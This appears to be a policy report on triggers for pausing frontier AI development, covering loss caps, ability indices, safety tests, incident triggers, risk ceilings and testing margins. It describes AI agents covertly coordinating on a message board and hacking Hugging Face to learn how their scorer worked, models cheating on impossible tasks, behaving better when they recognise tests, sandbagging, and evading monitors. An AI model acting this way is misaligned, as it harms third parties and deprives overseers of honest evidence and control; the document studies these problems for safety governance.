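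The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
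| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so the OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable with each other.)

The three Claude Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores more than ten points higher than the first. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which has a higher loss yet scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

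These examples come from a period when reinforcement learning was driving most of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve quickly. In Anthropic's data from June to November 2026, models with lower loss mostly have higher ability scores. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and the best internal model in November had 0.225 and 186.3. However, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

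Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with little sacrifice. It could change how training winds down in its last steps, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that doesn't predict the next token. After reinforcement learning the model might be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, the formula gives an infinite loss, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice this trick, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who can read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. In some cases it may be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure or has found a better way to train.

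Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies under a cap would probably take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue the score by illegitimate means. He offers some data on four models that went through later training at about the same time. In an automated audit that scored misalignment, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretrained base, scored 2.67.

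This is weak evidence for the objection. Kaplan himself calls it preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be undergoing a test. The comparison also varies the size of the base model, while the objection is about a company giving a small model far more reinforcement learning to make up for its size. Kaplan concedes that lower loss also carries a danger, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. He expects the monitors to improve along with the models.

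#### How much a cap would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much ability can still grow under a cap. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He measured the loss of each one's pretrained base, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear equation that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date. The date term gives the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss.

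Ability at fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data. This partly addresses critics' suspicion that OpenAI's choice of code had distorted its curve.

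If the same relationship holds at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. An improvement that now takes one year would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether it does hold, especially under an actual cap, when companies would move their best people and most of their computing power to the later stages of training, and ability could rise faster than he estimates. A cap on loss alone could therefore slow development, but halting it would also require restricting the later stages.

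Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing. They worry that existing pretrained models may be strong enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry about an overhang, in which companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the limit loosened, or one company broke it, ability could then jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Thieves could also take the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement. To address this, they would also limit research into pretraining algorithms, much as MIRI would.

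### General ability scores

A trigger can also be based on the finished model's measured ability. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) makes a poor long-term trigger because models eventually reach the top scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating.

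Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, it relies on item response theory, a statistical method for putting test-takers and tests on the same scale. Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a steepness a. In a simple version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

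1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should get half the points, one at 150 should get 73 percent, and one at 130 should get 27 percent. Models at 180 and 190 should get 98 and 99 percent, so this benchmark can barely distinguish them and a harder one is needed. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known results together. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, and new benchmarks can extend the scale upward when old ones become too easy.

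An index like this captures gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat during much of the period that followed. By contrast, 机器之心 reports that METR calculated OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. No fixed conversion between loss and index scores would have worked in both periods.

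Scores on the index are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a pause began at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had triggered it. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the page *Epoch AI*. A shared limit would need one agreed set of tests and a rule for adding new ones.

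A company could stay under a limit by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities during testing, giving it less time to think or fewer tools, or training it to fail on the kinds of task in the index while keeping its ability elsewhere. Differences in test settings already make scores hard to compare, since Kaplan's figures for Claude come from the best internal configuration and those for OpenAI's models from the public one. Kaplan thinks this measure is still harder to game than loss, because the company must either make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors can catch a lie. That argument is strongest for released models, which customers can test, whereas outsiders can test an internal model only with the access the company gives them.

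Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines several measures. Companies would continue to share loss data, but the limits would also depend on a general ability score, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI has sped up AI development. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. Anthropic had already suggested in September that companies publish how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Developers would also have to agree in advance what happens when one measure exceeds its limit and the others don't. If any one measure were enough to start a pause, o3 and GPT-4.5 could both have triggered it, but there would also be more false alarms.

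### What each number captures

| Measure | Earliest reading | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | The scale of a training run | Better algorithms and data, and experiments outside the run |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Scale, data and algorithms, as far as they improve prediction | Gains from reinforcement learning and other later training |
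| General ability score | After later training, with provisional readings along the way | The combined effect of all training on the tested skills | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover, and a narrow dangerous skill in an otherwise average model |

The earlier a developer can take a measurement, the less directly it indicates what the model will eventually be able to do. But a limit on compute can prevent a dangerous model from being built. By the time an ability score shows that a model is dangerous, the company already has it, its staff may be using it, and thieves may be trying to steal it.

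None of the three numbers shows by itself where danger begins. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said of OpenAI's curve that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A numerical trigger can make it much easier to agree that a model has crossed a threshold, but the people who set the threshold still have to guess how much ability is too much. If they guess too high, the rules will permit a dangerous model.

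## Triggers based on failed safety tests, incidents and estimated risk

Weapons tests, loss curves and ability scores measure how capable a model is. A pause can also depend on whether the model is under control, meaning that it stays within the limits its developer has set and the developer would notice if it didn't.

A trigger based on capability and one based on failed safety tests can stop different models. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to break into software, and added off-limits systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Yet Astra is better at hacking and is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A capability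 trigger could therefore stop Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol, while a trigger based on this test would do the reverse.

### Failed safety tests

The most obvious failure is misbehavior like GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a developer can also fail by being unable to show that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, describes this situation in its tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model does roughly an expert's work and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory and does not tie a halt in development to either tier. Its general rule is not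 to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" against sabotage by their models, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. It suggests supporting the argument with evidence that the models can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, that they have no tendency to deceive people, and that the company monitors and restricts their work. A company that couldn't make the argument would fail Anthropic's standard, even if nobody had seen a model do anything wrong. Anthropic expects to keep meeting it but doesn't guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

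That possibility makes a good result hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognized the test. A developer can also train away the misbehavior that a test measures. OpenAI worked especially hard on getting Astra to respect security restrictions, so the model's clean record is good evidence of how it behaves when it meets traps like the ones in the test, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

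The rule also has to specify the test conditions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A company could reasonably test the product its customers use, but its own staff may run the same model with fewer protections, as OpenAI's did in July.

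In August, OpenAI adopted a small conditional pause based on control. Automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it stops only the activity in question. Pachocki's monitoring milestones would apply a similar idea to all of a company's frontier development.

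### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone having told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

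OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each meant to work alone. According to the benchmark's creators, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

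Many of the agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

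OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

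The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read that much themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. They did not detect deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. OpenAI set the period they examined, and they did not assess whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern.

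Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he treats the incident as a warning because a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

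The problem extended beyond one badly designed test. The agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that severe forms of unauthorized communication had become more common as the run went on. A trigger based on that trend might have stopped the training before the attack. However, the result may be weak evidence about normal use, because OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible hacking tasks and turned off protections that its customers' models have. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack.

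### Incidents as triggers

OpenAI had not made an incident like this a trigger. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches a Critical capability and the company has not specified adequate safeguards. If it finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises only to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for investigating, containing and reporting incidents, but not for pausing development after one. Anthropic's main table of safety measures is also based on what models can do and how people use them.

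Critics who thought OpenAI was bound to pause therefore had to argue that the attack proved its models had a Critical capability. They made this case to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. The Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met a plain reading of this definition, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical.

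Hundreds of agents had escaped their restrictions and attacked another company, yet whether OpenAI had promised to stop depended partly on how serious the software flaws were. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, citing the incident and its preliminary evidence about Astra. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face attack alone.

A rule triggered by incidents would avoid that argument, because nobody disputes that the attack took place, but it would still have to set a minimum severity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. If each had triggered a pause, very little frontier development would have taken place. METR wants companies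 to log such cases and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, a milder response than a halt. A pause rule could cover only more serious incidents, such as unauthorized access to another company's systems.

An incident trigger can take effect only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents were doing. An OpenAI team had seen activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. A mandatory pause could make detection worse by discouraging companies from looking hard for incidents, unless outsiders have enough access to find them.

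### A ceiling on estimated risk

Capability tests, safety tests and incidents are indirect evidence of risk. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option for pacing AI development is to regulate the risk itself. Several independent assessors, each with roughly the same access to a company as an employee, would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to disaster. A regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, and if it exceeded a set ceiling, the company would have to change its plans.

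AI Futures Project illustrates this with a limit of about 1 percent per company per month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The group bases the figure on assumptions about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of takeover. With risk regulation, the United States might reduce the chance to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. The group then divides the 40 percent risk among three leading companies.

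If each company has a 1 percent chance of causing a takeover in a given month, it has a 99 percent chance of getting through the month without one. For three companies over 17 months, there are 3 × 17 = 51 such chances for something to go wrong. If nothing else affects the odds, the total risk is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent. The total depends heavily on how long the companies continue. At the same monthly rate it is about 30 percent after one year and 64 percent after 34 months. A company that slows down without becoming safer therefore uses up more of the total, and a regulator that wanted to hold the total at 40 percent for longer would have to keep lowering the monthly ceiling.

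The AI Futures Project admits that 1 percent is enormously high. For comparison, it cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit. The failure would also be far worse than a plane crash, since it would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone.

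The two limits are so far apart because the AI limit is a guess at the lowest risk the United States could achieve on its own while competing with China, rather than a level of risk anyone considers acceptable. The group would tighten the limit if China regulated similarly, and might relax it if China sped up. It also thinks even 1 percent could be extremely difficult to achieve.

#### Why the estimates depend on judgment

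Aviation engineers can estimate risk by testing parts until they break and studying a long record of flights, but there is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and waiting to collect one would defeat the purpose. Assessors would instead have to judge how fast AI will improve, how well a company's safeguards will work on models it hasn't built yet, and whether its managers would heed a warning. They would also have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. The AI Futures Project considers early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data center, more useful than late ones, such as a billion deaths, but also vaguer and harder to agree on.

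The choice of assessors could therefore decide whether a company has to stop. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 3.5 percent. The average is 1.5 percent, above the ceiling. If someone who estimates 0.5 percent replaces the most worried assessor, the average falls to 0.5 percent and the company may continue, even though its models haven't changed. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for lower numbers. It also worries that a government could use the system to favor or punish particular companies, because bias in a judgment call is very hard to prove.

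The group still prefers a well-run risk ceiling to its other options because it rewards safety as well as delay. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model and fixing the problem. A limit on computing power would give it no such incentive. Under a ceiling, companies might also agree to use AI methods that are ten times less efficient but safer. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, but uses them to explain whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. Unlike a ceiling, that standard could allow almost any risk if the benefits were large enough.

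### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Some people think there is no need to negotiate new triggers because models have already met the old ones. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, including AI that appears deceptive or misaligned, AI that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and AI with some ability to act as an agent. According to the post, models have done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place. The post puts little weight on whether a model has strictly met each condition, because it holds that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

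The list was made in hindsight. Someone imagining today what triggers people might have set in 2020 already knows which ones models have met, and may leave out others that would have seemed equally important then.

The more substantial reply is that these early signs were poor indicators of danger. OpenAI's account of the July incident mentions a game-playing program from about a decade ago that was supposed to finish a boat race but kept circling to collect the same rewards. Its behavior looked misaligned, so a rule with the post's wording would have called for a pause before 2020 over a program that posed no danger to anyone. Amodei's objection to the 2023 calls for a pause, that the models were too weak to learn much from, also applies to a pause that early. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models, by contrast, could greatly reduce the risk.

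The reply is convincing for the boat race and for "some" ability to act as an agent, which many harmless programs have. It is much less convincing for containment, because the imagined trigger required only a toy example, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped real restrictions and broke into a real company. People who dismiss the old triggers as premature should be able to name, in advance, an event that would be enough to justify a pause, and it would have to come before the swarm that Amodei fears controls the entire internet.

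## How a threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing

A trigger can start a pause only if somebody notices that a model has met it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models had already crossed the company's automated-research threshold, but Anthropic did not say it had met the threshold until more than three months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and judged its effect on the pace of research to be in line with existing trends. If the July models had in fact crossed the threshold, Anthropic did not know it for months.

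### Tests that draw out too little

Testers see what a model does under test conditions and have to infer what it could do for someone who tried harder. That inference is unreliable if the testers don't do enough to draw out the model's abilities. Refusals are a common problem, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a weapons test even though it has the knowledge to pass. Anthropic warned of these false negatives in its first policy in September 2023. It counted a model as having a dangerous ability if extra training, better prompts or tools could bring the ability out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Someone who stole the weights could probably train away the refusals for that amount.

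Testers have to try about as hard as a real attacker would, and doing so has become risky. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents internet access during a cyberattack evaluation because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. These precautions seem necessary, but an agent with fewer tools may show less of what it can do. Testers then need a realistic substitute for the open internet, or they have to trust a low score less.

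One suggestion from the 2023 debate was to have at least three evaluators compete, and to pay them according to how much ability they draw out of a model. This would give them a reason to keep trying after a disappointing result. A company hoping to release the model may not have that reason.

### Ability that arrives after the test

A thorough test can also go out of date because the model changes. A company that tested a model only after pretraining would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

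A model can keep becoming more capable after training ends, as users connect it to new tools, write software that helps it plan, or give it more computing time to work on a problem. They can also run many copies together. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and a test of one agent would not have shown what they could do once they shared information. Anthropic had mentioned in its 2023 policy that it is difficult to predict what a large collection of models could do together.

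The same policy included a plan in case Anthropic discovered such an error late. If a model already in use turned out to be able to pass a dangerous-capability test, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check whether existing uses created an emergency. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether, because it had set its triggers below the level it considered dangerous.

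### Gaps between tests and use before them

AISI's high-risk cyber evaluations stopped in August 2026, and most of its testing resumed around 1 October. During the break, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Anthropic ran its own tests on the model, but the break shows how a problem with one test can leave a gap while development continues.

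A gap of a given length matters more when progress is fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. (Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person.) During a two-month gap, task length would grow by 22 percent at the old pace and 41 percent at the new one.

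A company's staff can also use a model before anyone outside knows it exists. In Kaplan's November figures, Anthropic's best internal model was about seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, its newest public model. A rule that requires tests only before release would not cover the internal model, which might already be writing code and running experiments. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

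Anthropic addressed internal use in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the model comes into use between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from making that determination to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis. The deadline applies only to publication, so this rule would not by itself stop staff from using the model in the meantime.

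Companies can partly fill the gaps between scheduled tests with measurements they collect continuously, such as the share of research and development that AI leads at Anthropic. That figure would not show that a model had learned to design a pathogen, but a sudden jump in it could give the company a reason to run the next test early.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can rule out danger only if a model can still fail it. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is 240 times as long, and the model's true limit might have been 20 hours or 100. If the danger began at 50 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model had crossed the threshold.

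Harder tests make it possible to rule out danger again, but maybe not for long. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, making a test's tasks twice as long keeps it useful for only about four more months, and someone has to write the longer tasks and time people doing them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testers to start with simple questions and run the expensive tests only if a model did well. This saves effort as long as the harder test is ready when the easy one stops working.

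After that, the company has to rely on judgment. In its September system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

Testers can also look for the wrong ability. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation. A company that tests only for an AI able to replace its whole research staff could miss a dangerous acceleration while people are still involved in the research.

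### Models that recognize tests

In automated audits, Anthropic uses tools that interpret a model's internal activity to check whether the model has recognized that it is being tested. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

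The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The 43 percent figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better than it would in ordinary use, or by how much. Without that information, nobody knows how far to correct a good test result.

A small experiment suggests that the correction could sometimes be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the extra line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If a pause began at 20 percent, Fable 5.2 would have triggered it only in the runs without the line. The experiment took a couple of days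 and used the change in wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

A model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic anticipated that a misaligned model at a higher safety level might conceal its abilities in some tests. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

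In 2023, some supporters of conditional pauses answered this worry by arguing that fooling the evaluators would be extremely difficult, probably beyond what a human could do in the model's position. They thought a model would almost certainly pass, say, 10 of 12 tests of autonomous ability before it could fool them, so a pause triggered at 10 would come in time. This is a good reason to set triggers low, but it offers little reassurance once a model has passed the low trigger and its developer has continued.

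### The safety margin

Better tests can reduce these errors, but some will remain. The usual remedy is a safety margin between the trigger and the danger level, like the buffer Karnofsky proposed. Anthropic's first policy gave the margin a number based on effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique.

Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and aimed for a sixfold margin between the trigger and the danger level. Suppose a model falls just short of the trigger in one test. By the next test, its effective compute may be four times as high, which puts it above the trigger but still below the danger level. Anthropic then pauses unless the next level's protections are ready. The remaining factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) has to cover every other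 error, including weak elicitation.

Later versions of the policy removed the number:

| Version of Anthropic's policy | When the company assesses its models | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | About sixfold |
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements from later training | Not fixed; the company must show that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold |
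| 3.0, February 2026 | In risk reports every three to six months, with extra discussion of significantly more capable models | Not fixed |

In the changelog, Anthropic explains that testing every three months had forced teams to spend their time running frequent evaluations rather than making them more thorough. It also says the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. That is a fair objection to a precise figure, but somebody still has to decide how large a buffer is enough, and outsiders can't easily check that decision without a published number.

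Tests set at multiples of effective compute automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. At twice that pace, it takes just under four months. A fixed six-month schedule would allow a threefold increase between tests at the normal pace but a ninefold increase at the doubled pace, which is more than the original margin. However, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as prediction loss, which can miss gains from reinforcement learning. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from later training and tools.

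#### An illustrative calculation

The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve, how often people test them, and how much ability the tests miss. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. Suppose also that testers may detect only half the task length a model can handle, and that the company needs a month after a test to interpret the result and stop development.

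In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger although its true ability is twice as high. It then improves until the next test, and for another month while the company responds. The danger level must therefore be at least M times the trigger, where

M = E × 2^((T + R) / D)

E is the elicitation gap (here 2). T is the time between tests, R is the response time (here 1), and D is the doubling time of task length, all in months. With tests every three months and a doubling time of seven months, M is 2 × 2^(4/7), or about 3.0, so the trigger has to be at 160 / 3.0, or about 54 hours. If the doubling time falls to four months, M rises to 2 × 2^(4/4) = 4, and the trigger drops to 40 hours.

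A lower trigger also stops more harmless models. Suppose companies test six models that can do tasks of 20, 30, 45, 50, 70 and 120 hours, and the tests reveal their full ability. All six are below the danger level, so any pause they trigger is a false alarm.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Margin needed | Trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 3.0 times | 54 hours | 2 of 6 |
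| 4 months | 3 months | 4.0 times | 40 hours | 4 of 6 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 4.0 times | 40 hours | 4 of 6 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6.7 times | 24 hours | 5 of 6 |

More frequent testing and better elicitation both allow a higher trigger with fewer false alarms. If testers could draw out a model's full ability, every margin in the table would be half as large. But all four triggers are above the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure when it tested Mythos Preview, so a company would need longer tasks before it could apply any of them.

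The calculation also assumes that the company knows how fast models will improve. Suppose it sets the trigger at 54 hours, expecting a doubling every seven months, but just after a test, progress speeds up to a doubling every four months. A model that scored slightly under 54 hours on that test, but had a true ability of almost 108, would reach about 215 hours before the company stopped, a third above the danger level.

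Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. On three of the four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight trend from 2023 onward. If the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled within a year, as METR estimated, a margin the company had calculated from the earlier pace might have been too small by autumn 2026.

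### False alarms against missed alarms

A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but waiting makes it more likely to miss a real danger. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, examines this problem for automated AI research. It treats AI as dangerous if the AI could triple the company's 2020–23 pace of software progress, which means getting more ability from the same computing power. The company would measure its progress every two months and pause at twice the 2020–23 pace unless it had strong protections.

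To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, Forethought would require three years' worth of progress at the old pace within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. But such a long window delays the response to a sudden change. If the pace tripled overnight, the company would be at the danger level immediately but take nine months to meet the trigger. The 18-month window would then contain nine months at the old pace and nine at triple that pace, which together equal 36 months of progress at the old pace.

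Forethought would also count one year's worth of progress in six months as a trigger if AI was very likely to be the cause. If the pace of progress tripled overnight, this trigger would take three months to be met. That is still slow, so Forethought adds a second trigger that doesn't depend on measured acceleration. The AI company would test whether AI could carry out a range of research tasks on its own, choosing tasks so that a model that failed them was very unlikely to be able to triple the pace of progress.

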